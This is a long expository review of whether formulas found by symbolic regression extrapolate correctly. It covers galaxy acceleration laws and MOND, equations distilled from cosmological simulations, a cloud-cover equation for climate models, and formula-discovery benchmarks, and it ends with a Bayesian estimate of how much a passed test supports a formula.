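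Widely separated pairs of stars could test the law without dark matter, because any dark matter near the Sun has a negligible effect on them. The Sun's own pull drops to a₀ at about 7,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and some pairs are that far apart. MOND predicts that these stars should orbit about 20% faster than Newton's law allows. The results conflict:

- January 2026: *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration from a Highest-quality Sample* (2026) reports a departure from Newton's law in 36 pairs.
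- February 2026: *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) reports no departure, with Newton's law up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND in its cleanest sample.
- March 2026: *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) also reports none.
- July 2026: *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026) re-examines the negative studies and reports the departure again.

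Unseen third stars speed up the visible ones, so contamination tends to look like MOND. This makes results that favor MOND harder to trust than results against it.

Rotation speeds alone don't settle whether dark matter or MOND is right. Da Silva, an independent researcher, fitted both to 175 galaxies in a preprint. A dark matter halo with two adjustable constants per galaxy fitted better in 96 galaxies and MOND in 79, after a penalty for the halo's extra constants. When the halos had to match cosmological simulations, they fitted better in 86 galaxies and MOND in 89. The margin was often much larger where the halo fitted better than where MOND did. MOND fitted better mainly in dwarf galaxies where the rotation speed rises slowly with distance from the centre.

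### Searching every short formula

Astronomers plot g_obs, which they calculate from the measured speeds, against g_bar, which they calculate from the visible stars and gas. Points from many galaxies fall close to a single curve, called the radial acceleration relation. MOND requires such a curve, while with dark matter it has to emerge from the complicated process of galaxy formation.

Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, asked which formula best describes the curve. They fitted formulas directly to the measurements, not to a neural network, so their study is about symbolic regression rather than distillation. The data were 2,696 points in 147 galaxies from SPARC, a public collection of rotation measurements. Values of g_bar ranged from 8.3 × 10⁻¹³ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ m/s², so even the largest was a thousandth of Neptune's acceleration.

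Most symbolic regression programs try only some of the possible formulas and can miss a good one. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a test of five such programs, including PySR, on noise-free data from a bell curve. Only one found the curve, in a needlessly long form. For the galaxies, Desmond and colleagues therefore generated every formula up to complexity 9 that could be built from arithmetic, powers, squares, square roots, reciprocals and the exponential. They fitted the constants of each of these roughly 22 million formulas.

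They ranked the formulas by description length, the amount of information needed to state a formula and then the data's deviations from it. Lower is better. The score has three parts, which for the winning formula were:

- −1,279.1 for the deviations, a measure of fit that can be negative
- 14.5 for the structure, which is nine symbols of five different kinds, or 9 × ln 5
- 14.0 for the constants, which cost more the more precisely they must be stated

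The total is −1,250.6. A formula that scores one unit lower than another counts as 2.7 times more probable. The method thus has a built-in simplicity prior, but the user doesn't have to decide how much accuracy an extra symbol must add.

### What the top formulas predict outside the data

At least 17 formulas beat the usual MOND forms. The table shows some of them, where x is g_bar and all accelerations are in units of 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². The predictions are approximate because they are calculated from the published constants, which are rounded. The last column gives the prediction at Neptune's acceleration as a multiple of Newton's value.

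| Rank | Formula for g_obs | Score behind the best | At x = 1 | At x = 0.001 | At Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 × (abs(x − 0.02)^0.38 + x) | 0 | 1.67 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 2 | abs(0.64^x − 0.99)^0.36 + x | 2.7 | 1.69 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 140^(abs(x − 0.02)^0.14 − 0.89) | 6.2 | 1.70 | 0.21 | Hundreds or thousands |
| 6 | √x × exp(½ abs(x − 0.02)^0.36) | 20.3 | 1.64 | 0.036 | Over 100 million |
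| 7 | x^0.52 / 1.87^(0.52x) + x | 22.1 | 1.72 | 0.029 | 1.00 |
| – | MOND, simple form | 55.8 | 1.67 | 0.034 | 1.00 |
| – | MOND, exponential form | 57.9 | 1.64 | 0.034 | 1.00 |

In the middle of the data range, the formulas agree to within about 5%. At x = 0.001, one-eighth of the smallest measured value, they differ by a factor of seven. At Neptune's acceleration, the winning formula is 16% too low and others are far too high. Formula 6 is the only one of the top ten that behaves exactly as MOND requires at very low accelerations, but it has the largest errors at high ones.

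The winning formula behaves strangely even within the range of the data. At x = 0.02 its power term vanishes, so the predicted acceleration drops below what Newton's law gives for the visible matter alone. The top six formulas all have a kink near this point. Desmond and colleagues think this is a side effect of allowing only short formulas, since a kink is the simplest way to change a curve's slope sharply. They expect longer formulas to bend more smoothly, and they doubt that the top formulas behave correctly at low accelerations.

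The scores are also less decisive than they look. They make the winner about 10²⁴ times more probable than the simple MOND form, but this treats all 2,696 points as independent, when any error in a galaxy's distance, tilt or stellar mass affects all of its points.

### The same search on data from a known law

Most of the top formulas approach a constant as g_bar goes to zero, whereas MOND requires g_obs to scale as the square root of g_bar. This could be evidence against MOND, or the data could be too limited to show the square root. To find out which, Desmond and colleagues made mock data from the exponential MOND form. They kept SPARC's g_bar values and error bars, calculated g_obs from the formula and added random noise. They then ran the same search on ten such datasets combined.

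It did not pick the formula that had generated the data. The winner was

g_obs = 0.0091 + 0.63x + √x,

and 15 formulas scored better than the true one, which got a probability of 0.1% against the winner's 56%. The true formula was within reach of the search, which had generated a version of it with an adjustable constant in place of the 1. That version came 41st, and the researchers scored the exact formula separately.

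All ten of the best formulas had about the right slope at both ends of the data, but only two kept the correct square root below the data's range. Above it, most of them gave about 0.64 times Newton's value, even though the formula that generated the data becomes Newton's law there. The fitted uncertainty on the 0.64 was only about 0.003, more than a hundred times smaller than the actual error, because it measures how well the data fix the constant assuming the formula has the right form, which these formulas did not.

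The winning formula ranked first partly because its structure is simple, but it also fitted the mock data slightly better than the true formula did. Using ten datasets should have averaged out most of the luck, so a more likely cause of the better fit is the method's approximate treatment of errors in g_bar, which Desmond and colleagues found to be slightly biased. They warn that adding points with the same range and uncertainties would not make the true formula rank first, although wider-ranging or more precise measurements would.

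A second mock test used a more realistic version of MOND, in which the gravity of surrounding galaxies affects motions inside a galaxy. Its formula has complexity 59, far above the limit of 9. When the researchers scored it anyway, it fitted almost as well as the best short formula but scored 130 units worse, nearly all because of its length.

The search would therefore probably have missed MOND even if MOND were true, so its failure to find MOND in the real galaxies is only weak evidence against the theory. Desmond and colleagues conclude that the SPARC relation alone can neither demonstrate nor rule out a law of this kind. Every formula also fit the real data much worse than it fit the mock data, so either the relation is more complicated than a single curve or the error model is too simple.

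The same problem appears in cosmology. Desmond reports a search for a formula for the universe's expansion rate H at redshift z, a measure of how far back in time astronomers are looking. The best formula for 32 measurements was H² = θ(1 + z)², where θ is a fitted constant. It scored as 1,240 times more probable than the standard Friedmann equation, in which H² contains a constant and a term in (1 + z)³. The two formulas give similar values over the range of the data, but at the redshift of the cosmic microwave background, about 1,100, the short formula would give less than a tenth of the correct expansion rate. Desmond does not conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong, because these data could not be expected to identify it even if it were true.

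### Newer data and analyses

Gravitational lensing can extend the galaxy relation to lower accelerations. A galaxy's gravity slightly bends the light of galaxies behind it, and averaging this effect over many galaxies gives the pull far outside the visible disk. According to Desmond's review of MOND, the relation appears to continue unchanged to very low g_bar, although the measurements become less reliable below 10⁻¹³ m/s². At that acceleration, the best-scoring formula from the 2023 search predicts a pull more than five times as strong as the MOND forms predict. If the lensing result holds, that formula is wrong just outside the range of the data it was fitted to.

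*NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) tested prediction on unfamiliar galaxies instead of unfamiliar accelerations. The program was given the contributions of gas and stars separately and searched for a way to combine them. A law in one combined variable, fitted to 34 galaxies, predicted 14 others to within a factor of 1.35, typically. A flexible model of both variables was off by a factor of about 4.5. Each galaxy traces only a thin line through the space of the two variables, so the data barely constrained the flexible model between the lines. The improvement came from reducing two variables to one, and many different curves in that one variable would have given the same improvement.

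Small corrections to the curve are just as hard to determine. *An Identifiability Audit of One-Parameter Structural Corrections to the Radial Acceleration Relation* (Sosna, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests a correction for how compact each galaxy is. The correction improved the fit to 126 galaxies, but it predicted left-out galaxies no better than a correction based on mass alone, and worse than one based on the quality rating of each galaxy's data. Among about 60 faint, gas-rich galaxies, deviations from the curve correlated with compactness, but Sosna could not tell whether this reflected the galaxies' structure or gas motions that the model left out.

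## Two formulas carried from one simulator to another

In the galaxy studies, formulas that gave similar results within the range of measured accelerations gave different results outside it. Two other studies tested formulas on data from a different source, such as another simulator. One distilled a graph network into equations that estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains. The other searched directly for an equation for cloud cover in climate models. Both formulas did well on new data, but in the harder tests they did so only after the researchers refitted constants to those data.

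### Estimating matter from the speeds of halos

Ω_m is the share of the universe's energy that consists of matter, including dark matter, and is about 0.3 in the real universe. In *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) estimated it from the positions and speeds of halos, without using their masses. Their training data came from 1,000 simulations with Ω_m between 0.1 and 0.5, all run with Gadget, a gravity-only program. Each simulation covers a cube about 120 million light years on a side, and its catalogues list roughly 1,000 to 6,000 halos.

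The network links halos less than about 6.5 million light years apart and computes a message of two numbers for each linked pair. From a halo's speed and the sum of its messages, it computes two numbers for that halo. It then adds these up over all the halos and converts the two totals into an estimate of Ω_m. PySR found five equations: two for the messages, two for the halo numbers and one for the last step. The message equations are

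e₁ = 1.32 |d + 0.21| + 0.12d − 0.12(γ + β) + 0.21

e₂ = |1.62d + 0.45| + 1.98d + 0.55

Here v_i is the speed of halo i minus 189 km/s, the mean speed in the training data, divided by δ = 129 km/s, the spread of those speeds. The difference between the two halos' rescaled speeds is d = v_i − v_j. The variable γ is the distance between the halos as a fraction of the linking distance, and β, which runs from −1 to 1, is the direction to the neighbour relative to the centre of the catalogue.

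Speed matters far more than position in these equations. If halo i goes from matching its neighbour's speed to exceeding it by 129 km/s, e₁ rises by 1.44, while distance and direction together can change e₁ by at most 0.36. Positions matter mainly because they determine which halos count as neighbours.

The first halo number is

u₁ = 1.21^(v_i) × 0.77^(3.29E₁ + E₂) + 0.12,

where E₁ and E₂ are the sums of the messages that the halo receives. A halo of average speed with no neighbours contributes 1.12 to the total. One equally fast neighbour at half the linking distance, with β at zero, lowers this to 0.65, and five such neighbours lower it to 0.16. The total of u₁ is therefore roughly a count of isolated halos. The equation for the second number contains the square root of log(0.16^x), where x is a weighted sum of the messages and the halo's speed. The logarithm cancels the power, so this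 is just the square root of a multiple of x. The five equations contain 24 fitted constants, not counting the linking distance and the two constants that rescale the speeds.

Shao and colleagues also edited the message equations by hand, replacing terms such as PySR's 1.05v_i − v_j with plain differences so that the two halos would enter in the same way. On Gadget simulations held out from training, the average relative error in Ω_m fell from 7.1% to 6.7%, compared with 6.4% for the network. Guessing the best single value every time would give an error of about 38%.

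### Halos from other programs

The first transfer tests applied the network and the equations, without refitting, to halos from other gravity-only programs. On four of these programs, the network's error was about 7% and the equations' about 8%. The programs solve the same equations of gravity by different numerical methods, so this test mainly measures sensitivity to numerical error. A harder test used halos from IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, two sets of simulations that also model gas, stars and black holes. There, the network and the equations both had errors of about 7%.

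When a different program identified the halos in the Gadget simulations, the errors rose to 8.8% for the network and 9.2% for the equations. On average, then, the equations did about as well as the network on halos. But at the edges of the range of minimum halo masses used in training, the network's estimates were biased for extreme values of Ω_m, while the equations' were not.

The network had this robustness before anyone distilled it. Shao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Robust field-level inference of cosmological parameters with dark matter halos*, had already trained a larger network with an error of about 6% that carried over to the same kinds of simulators. When they also gave the network each halo's concentration and maximum orbital speed, it became more accurate on Gadget but stopped working on the others. They suggest that the simulators model the interiors of halos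 differently. Good transfer therefore depended on leaving out inputs on which the simulators differ, a choice people made before the search for formulas began.

### Galaxies and the constant δ

Shao and colleagues also applied the network and the equations to galaxies, which were not in the training data for either. Galaxies trace matter differently from halos, since a large halo can hold several galaxies and a small one none. The network's estimates were inaccurate in all six sets of simulations. The equations were also inaccurate with the original value of δ. Refitting δ for each set gave the errors below. SB28 uses the IllustrisTNG model but varies 28 of its parameters, five of them cosmological.

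| Simulations | Refitted δ (km/s) | Error, all catalogues | Error, catalogues with 1,000 to 6,000 galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 126.5 | 15.4% | 9.8% |
| IllustrisTNG | 99.6 | 12.9% | 10.3% |
| SB28 | 100.0 | 16.2% | 12.2% |
| SIMBA | 122.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Magneticum | 147.2 | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| SWIFT-EAGLE | 114.5 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The smallest error comes from the weakest test, because all 64 SWIFT-EAGLE simulations start from the same initial conditions and have an Ω_m of 0.3. Fitting δ to them tunes the equations toward that one known value.

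Shao and colleagues count the galaxy results as a case where the equations extrapolate and the network does not. But they refitted the equations and left the network unchanged. The network's speeds are divided by the same δ, so they could have refitted δ for the network too, without changing its weights, but the paper does not report this test. Since the equations closely matched the network on halos and also failed on galaxies before the refit, the refit may account for much of the equations' advantage.

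This refit used new data, unlike the usual one at the end of distillation, and the data came from galaxy simulations whose Ω_m was known. In the real universe, Ω_m is the unknown. The fitted δ varies from about 100 to 147 km/s between simulators, and nobody knows which value would suit real galaxies. Shao and colleagues leave this to future work and mention fitting δ to a subset of the data or averaging over its possible values.

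The equations were also less accurate outside their training range. They tended to underestimate Ω_m for catalogues with far fewer galaxies than the training catalogues had halos, and to overestimate it for catalogues with far more. This is why the errors for Astrid fall so much in the last column.

The formulas also depend on how the simulation handles the edges of its cube. Simulators usually treat opposite faces of the cube as joined, so a halo near one face has neighbours near the opposite face. Real surveys have edges, and about 29% of the cube's volume lies within the linking distance of a face. When Shao and colleagues cut 100 cubes out of a larger simulation with Ω_m of 0.31 and left the faces unjoined, every estimate shifted in the same direction. They corrected this by adding a constant of size 0.19, or about 0.08 in Ω_m if the equations' output is on the rescaled range used in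 training. The remaining error was about 11%.

### Speculation about a law

Shao and colleagues speculate that the equations reflect "a fundamental physics relation" between Ω_m and the positions and speeds of halos or galaxies. They cite known links between galaxy motions and the amount of matter, such as the cosmic virial theorem, which relates the relative velocities of galaxies to how strongly they cluster. They also allow that the equations may just use information on scales that galaxy formation does not affect.

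They interpret v_i − v_j in the messages as a sign of how strongly two halos attract each other, because a stronger pull makes objects move faster relative to one another. But v_i − v_j is a difference between two speeds and ignores direction, so it is zero for two halos moving toward each other at 200 km/s each, just as it is for two halos drifting side by side. The term β has a similar problem, because it depends on the centre of the catalogue, and a cube with joined faces has no physical centre.

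### Newer tests of networks across simulators

Neural networks can also estimate Ω_m in galaxy simulators they weren't trained on if their training data are varied enough. *Galaxy Phase-Space and Field-Level Cosmology* (2025) recounts an earlier test in which a network trained on Astrid galaxies predicted Ω_m across five models of galaxy formation. Astrid's galaxies are more varied than those of IllustrisTNG or SIMBA. Shao and colleagues describe their equations' errors as comparable to those of this network, which was trained directly on galaxies.

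Training on a less suitable simulator gives worse results. In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) built a new set of simulations that treat exploding stars and black holes differently. They applied a graph network trained on IllustrisTNG galaxies to these simulations without changing its weights. The network failed to recover Ω_m and underestimated its uncertainty. Most of the failures, like those of the equations, came from simulations with unfamiliar numbers of galaxies, in this case more than any in the training data. On simulations within the training range, its error in Ω_m was only 1.5 times its error on IllustrisTNG.

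Nagamine and colleagues also question how different the older simulators are. IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid use different numerical methods, but they have similar rules for driving gas out of galaxies, and their developers tuned them to match a similar set of observations. A formula or network that works on all three has therefore passed fewer than three independent tests.

Some tasks transfer between simulators more easily than estimating Ω_m. Thakkar and Shah (2026), in *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification*, trained networks to decide whether a galaxy lies in a void, sheet, filament or knot of the dark matter. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and weights the four classes equally. On Astrid, their best network scored 0.646 when trained on Astrid and 0.621 when trained on IllustrisTNG. On IllustrisTNG, the version trained on SIMBA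 scored 0.011 higher than the one trained on IllustrisTNG. The lowest scores came from cubes with fewer than about 100 galaxies.

### An equation for cloud cover

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide, and most clouds are smaller than that, so the models need a rule that estimates the cloudy fraction of a cell from its averages of quantities such as humidity and temperature. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, searched for such a rule in global simulations with a grid of about 2.5 kilometres, fine enough to represent storms. They averaged the simulation output over cells of about 80 kilometres.

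They did not distill the equation from a network. PySR fitted it directly to the simulation data, and networks helped only to choose its five inputs: relative humidity, temperature, cloud water, cloud ice and the change of humidity with height. From about 600 candidates, Grundner and colleagues kept those that were accurate, readable and physically sensible. Rounded, the chosen equation is

cloud cover = 0.44 + 1.16h − 0.0145t + 2.03h² + 0.00066t²h + 0.20(g + 3)g² − 1/(w/1.16 + s/0.31 + 1.06)

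where h is relative humidity minus 0.60, t is temperature minus 257 kelvin, g is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height, and w and s are milligrams of cloud water and cloud ice per kilogram of air. It has 10 constants in this form and 11 in the form that PySR used.

Grundner and colleagues set seven physical conditions for a good equation. Cloud cover must:

- lie between 0 and 100%
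- be zero where there is no cloud water or ice
- not fall as humidity rises
- not fall as cloud water rises
- not fall as cloud ice rises
- not rise with temperature
- change smoothly

They enforce the first two outside the formula, by cutting off impossible values and setting cover to zero in cells without water or ice. The third needed an extra rule that applies in about 1% of cases. The temperature condition does not hold everywhere, and setting cover to zero makes it jump in 0.35% of the cells without water or ice. In the simulation data themselves, the conditions on cloud water, cloud ice and temperature held in only about three-quarters of the regions the researchers checked.

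On the storm simulations, the equation explained 94% of the variation in cloud cover, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A network with the same five inputs explained 96%, and one with 24 inputs had a typical error of 5.5 points. The equation is readable but somewhat less accurate than the networks.

### Retuning on weather data

Grundner and colleagues tested how well the models transferred to ERA5, a reanalysis, which combines a weather model with past observations. ERA5's largest values of cloud ice are twice those in the storm simulations. Without retuning, no model explained more than 15% of the variation. Among the models whose errors the paper gives, the networks had the smallest typical error, about 17 points.

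The researchers then retuned all the constants or weights of each model on the same samples of ERA5, starting from the values learned on the storm simulations. The samples ranged from one column of air at one moment to 100 columns at 1,368 moments. The errors below are in percentage points of cloud cover, calculated from the published squared errors. The number of network weights is estimated from the networks' described size.

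| Model | Numbers retuned | Error after the smallest sample | Error after the largest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 10 or 11 | 12.1 | 7.8 |
| Polynomial with six terms | 8 | 16.0 | 10.3 |
| Network with five inputs | Roughly 1,000 | 14.1 | 5.4 |
| Network with six inputs | Roughly 1,000 | 14.1 | 5.0 |

The equation did best when there was hardly any data. A column has 27 layers, so the smallest sample has at most 27 values, which constrain ten constants much better than a thousand weights. With the largest sample, the networks were ahead again, and the models ranked in the same order as on the storm simulations. So the equation's advantage came from having few constants and a form that was already roughly right. Having few constants was not enough, since the polynomial has even fewer and did worse.

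Refitting made the two constants that set the sensitivity to cloud water and cloud ice about six times larger. The humidity-gradient term, 0.20(g + 3)g², shrank to about an eighth of its strength, and removing it made no difference on ERA5. Grundner and colleagues had attributed this term to low, thin clouds over the oceans and gave a plausible physical explanation. They also note that storm simulations on a 2.5-kilometre grid still distort such clouds, so the term may partly describe the simulator.

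The models transferred to finer grids without retuning. When the researchers averaged the storm simulations over cells of 40 or 20 kilometres instead of 80, all the models they compared improved, including an older two-constant formula. The equation and the six-input network did best at 20 kilometres. The likely reason for the improvement is that averages over smaller cells give more information about the clouds inside them, which would help any reasonable model.

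### Good transfer without a fundamental law

Cloud cover in a large cell is the fraction of its roughly one thousand small cells that are cloudy, and a small cell counts as cloudy if its water and ice exceed a threshold. The expected cloud cover is therefore the probability that a small cell exceeds the threshold. Grundner and colleagues show in an appendix how the equation's constants could follow from this. If the amounts of water and ice follow exponential distributions, the constants for water and ice depend on how fast each distribution falls off.

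## How often a formula that extrapolates well is the right one

The cloud-cover equation transferred to new data, but nobody considers it a law of nature. Researchers who test formula-search methods on synthetic data often assume that a formula that predicts well outside its training range is the true one. Garmaev and colleagues, for example, call low extrapolation error "a practical proxy for recovering the true governing expression".

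Every dataset in their benchmark comes from a short true formula. A flexible model can fit the points inside the training range but usually fails outside it, while a model with the true form stays accurate. They also distrust comparing formulas directly, because software cannot always determine whether two expressions are algebraically equal.

This argument shows that a true form should extrapolate well, but the proxy also requires that wrong forms rarely do. That is a reasonable assumption on their benchmark, because the data had no noise. Outside the training range, the squared errors of their network, the Complex Equation Learner, were below one millionth on all ten formulas, and a wrong form would be very unlikely to come that close. The standard for good extrapolation is much looser with noisy data, and the wrong formula for F-2 met it.

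Even without noise, low error did not mean exact recovery. One target, (0.53 − 2.94x)/(2.32x + 1.80), takes about a dozen symbols and operations to write. The learned formulas averaged 27 symbols and operations over five runs, although their squared error outside the training range was only about 0.000000002. Garmaev and colleagues suspect that the extra length comes from leftover terms that barely affect the error, and they leave readers to check whether the printed formulas are equivalent to the true ones. A slightly wrong denominator causes its largest errors near a pole, where the denominator reaches zero, but they kept poles out of the extrapolation range and dropped every point with a value above 100.

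### Accurate formulas and true formulas on LLM-SRBench

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scored accuracy and recovery separately. It tests searches in which a language model proposes the formulas. Such models can reproduce famous equations from memory when they see the variable names, so the 239 problems avoid familiar forms. Of these, 111 rearrange a known physics formula, for example by solving an energy equation for the mass. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones, as in a reaction rate that includes the cosine of a logarithm.

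A formula counts as accurate if its largest relative error over the test points is at most 10%. The language model GPT-4o judged whether each formula recovered the true one by comparing the two with their constants removed. Its judgements matched the researchers' in 123 of 130 sampled cases.

The table compares PySR, which received only the numbers, with LLM-SR, in which a language model writes candidate formulas as code and an optimiser fits the constants. The LLM-SR columns give the best accuracy and the best recovery achieved with any of three language models, so the two scores may come from different models. These scores appear to come from test data inside the training range.

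| Problems | PySR, accurate | PySR, true form | LLM-SR, accurate | LLM-SR, true form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics formulas | 57% | 8% | 40% | 32% |
| Chemistry | 42% | 0% | 67% | 11% |
| Biology | 25% | 0% | 58% | 25% |
| Physics with invented terms | 30% | 5% | 36% | 10% |
| Material science | 68% | 0% | 88% | 20% |

On the problems with invented terms, PySR produced about 50 accurate formulas and only two true ones. LLM-SR with the small language model Llama 3.1 8B was accurate on 22 of the 25 material science problems and found the true form for one, so at least 21 of its 24 wrong formulas were accurate.

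Formulas with the true form sometimes failed the accuracy test. On the rearranged formulas, a method called SGA, using GPT-4o-mini, found the true form 11 times but was accurate only 9 times. A formula with the true form can fail because its constants are poorly fitted, or because the true value is near zero somewhere, where even a tiny error is large in relative terms.

For the problems with invented terms, Shojaee and colleagues also held out data beyond the training range. Most of these problems describe a system that changes over time, with 5,000 points between times 0 and 60. They held out the last 500 points, which extend the training range by only about a ninth. In material science, they held out the top tenth of the temperatures. All the methods had larger errors outside the training range, and LLM-SR had the smallest errors both inside and outside it.

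Shojaee and colleagues report a strong correlation between recovery of the true form and accuracy outside the range, and conclude that testing outside the range is a powerful way to assess whether a method discovers equations that generalise. But each point in their main chart represents a combination of a method and a language model, averaged over all the problems with invented terms. The correlation therefore shows that methods which recover more true forms also extrapolate better on average, but not how likely a particular formula is to be true if it extrapolates well. A method could score highest on both measures even if most of its accurate formulas were wrong.

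Later work has found recovery no easier. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) tested several methods on the benchmark, inside and outside the range, and reports recovery rates below 10%.

### Networks against formulas on doubled ranges

Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, compared formulas with networks. They chose 13 known formulas with two to four variables, trained a ReLU network on 10,000 points from each, and ran seven methods that search for formulas. If a variable ranged from −5 to 5 in training, the extrapolation test used values from −10 to −5 and from 5 to 10. They ran every method ten times on fresh data.

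Morales and Sheppard's own method, SeTGAP, distils the network. It varies one input at a time while holding the others at several random settings, and a transformer trained on artificial examples generates candidate forms for the resulting curves. SeTGAP then merges these forms, one variable at a time, and fits the constants to the original data. It found the true form in all 130 runs and extrapolated better than the network on all 13 problems. On one problem its squared error was 0.04, compared with 2,330 for the network. Morales and Sheppard chose the problems themselves, but the result shows that distillation can recover a true formula from a network that extrapolates badly.

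The other six methods gave 76 combinations of method and problem, after excluding two that could not run. In 47 of these, the method never found the true form in ten runs. In 22 of those 47, its average error outside the training range was still lower than the network's.

The problem E1 shows how little it can take to beat a network. The true formula is roughly

y = 0.61x₀x₁ + 1.1 sin(2.25(x₀ − ⅔)(x₁ − ⅔)).

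In the first run, PySR returned 0.61x₀x₁. Leaving out the sine gives a mean squared error of about 0.6, compared with 431 for the network. The formula's error is about 700 times smaller than the network's, even though the formula lacks one of the two terms. The missing term matters less outside the training range, because the product keeps growing while the sine stays bounded.

In another problem, E8, the outside region is easier than the inside:

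y = x₀⁴/(x₀⁴ + 1) + x₁⁴/(x₁⁴ + 1).

This function is zero at the origin and levels off near 2. In the first run, the method TaylorGP returned the constant 2. When both variables are between 5 and 10 in absolute value, the constant's squared error is about 0.000001, compared with 0.017 for the network. Testing further from the origin would make the constant look even better, and only data near the origin would show that it is wrong.

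Some wrong formulas not only beat a network but extrapolated almost perfectly. On E13, PySR found the true form in eight of ten runs, and its error averaged 2.72 with a standard deviation of 8.16. Over ten runs, a standard deviation three times the average means that one run accounts for practically all the error, so at least one of the two runs with the wrong form had almost no error. By the same calculation, at least two of the three wrong runs on E12 also had almost no error. These formulas may have differed from the true ones only by small extra terms, so the errors can't show how wrong the formulas were.

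A stricter test compares each method with the other five instead of with the network. Of the 47 combinations that never found the true form, only four had the lowest error of any method. In three of those four cases, none of the six methods ever found the true form, so a wrong formula had to have the lowest error. Beating other formulas is stronger evidence than beating a network, but only if some of those formulas are good.

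### Training on a model's guesses

A formula can also extrapolate better without any new information about the system. Ramlan and Kronberger (2025) tested this in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* They trained a teacher model on real data, then made new inputs by randomly shifting, by small amounts, the tenth of the training points in the sparsest regions. They used the teacher's predictions as the outputs for these inputs and retrained a student model on the real data plus the synthetic points, about one for every nine real ones.

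The teachers and students were a neural network, a random forest (an average of many decision trees, which predicts a constant far from its data) and two versions of PySR, one that picked its formula by the built-in score and one that picked the formula with the lowest training error. Pairing each teacher with each student on six datasets gave 96 combinations.

The guesses reduced the error outside the data in 52 of the 96 pairings, and the improvement was statistically significant in 43 of those 52. The significance test was only for improvement, so it doesn't show how many of the other 44 pairings became reliably worse.

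PySR improved in about two-thirds of the pairings in which it was the student. A neural network's predictions cut PySR's extrapolation error by almost half on the AF2 dataset, but raised it by 21% or 31% on red wine ratings, depending on the version of PySR.

The network's guesses contain no new measurements, so the gains can't come from new evidence about a law. The guesses probably help by restraining formulas that would otherwise give extreme values where data are sparse. In AF2, the network's guesses improved the formula's extrapolation, which reverses the usual account of distillation.

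Ramlan and Kronberger suggest training several versions and choosing between them with held-back data from inside the range, because performance inside almost always predicted performance outside in their tests. But in the equation-learner results, models with equal errors inside the range differed enormously outside it. The tests themselves may explain the difference, since Ramlan and Kronberger count regions where training data are sparse as outside, and these may be only just beyond the dense part of the data.

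### How scoring changes the result

Many benchmarks leave some test points out of the score. *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier protocol and discards the 5% of test points with the largest relative errors for each equation. A formula counts as accurate if all the remaining errors are at most 1%.

Discarding some points is reasonable, because one true value near zero can make a correct formula fail. But a wrong formula often goes wrong first in a narrow strip at the edge of the data. If that strip holds 5% of the test points, the rule removes exactly the points that would have shown that the formula is wrong.

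Huang and colleagues also measure how far each formula's structure is from the true one. They count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, ignoring the values of constants, and divide by the size of the true formula. Their method searches for formulas with both low error and low estimated distance, using a trained model that estimates the distance without seeing the true formula. On the benchmark's physics problems with invented terms, 89% of its formulas were accurate, but the average distance was 0.24, or about a quarter of the true formula's size. That average may reflect many exact matches and a few distant misses.

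Replacing the estimated distance with a second measure of error lowered accuracy to 74% and raised the average distance to 0.36. Guiding the search toward the right structure therefore also improved the numerical fit, which supports a link between truth and accuracy. In one search, the program built on a candidate with about 20 times the error of an alternative, because it estimated that the candidate's structure was closer to the right one. The next formula had practically zero error. A search guided by error alone would probably have passed over that candidate.

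A formula with the right form can still have a large error. Huang and colleagues give the example of exp(1.05x), which has the same form as exp(x) but is 65% too high at x = 10.

Dividing the error by the variation in the test data can also distort a comparison. Shojaee and colleagues measured error this way and found that it grew more outside the range in chemistry and biology than in physics and material science. Reactions and populations often settle toward a steady value, so their last 500 points may hardly vary, and dividing by that small variation would make even a tiny error look large. The chemistry and biology problems may therefore be no harder to extrapolate than those in physics and material science.

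### From a passed test to a degree of belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a passed test should raise belief in a formula. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the formula has the true form. Let t be the chance that a true form passes the test and f the chance that a wrong one does. If the formula passes, the probability that its form is true becomes

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

When p = 0.1 and t = 0.95, the probability that a passing formula is right depends on f, the rate at which wrong forms pass. If f is 20%, the probability is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.18), or 0.35. If f is 1%, it is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.009), or 0.91.

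The benchmarks above give rough values of f for some common tests. The table keeps p and t fixed.

| Test | Chance that a wrong form passes | Belief after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% inside the range (LLM-SR with Llama, material science) | At least 0.88 | At most 0.11 |
| Lower error than a network on doubled ranges | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| An illustrative moderate test | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Lowest error of six formula searches on doubled ranges | 0.09 | 0.55 |
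| An illustrative strict test | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The measured rates come from problems that the researchers chose, and two of the rates come from averages over ten runs, so they can't be applied directly to another field. The value of t is too high for some tests, since at least two of SGA's 11 true forms failed on accuracy. The prior of 0.1 is only an illustration, because a realistic prior depends on how strongly simplicity and the choice of functions count as evidence.

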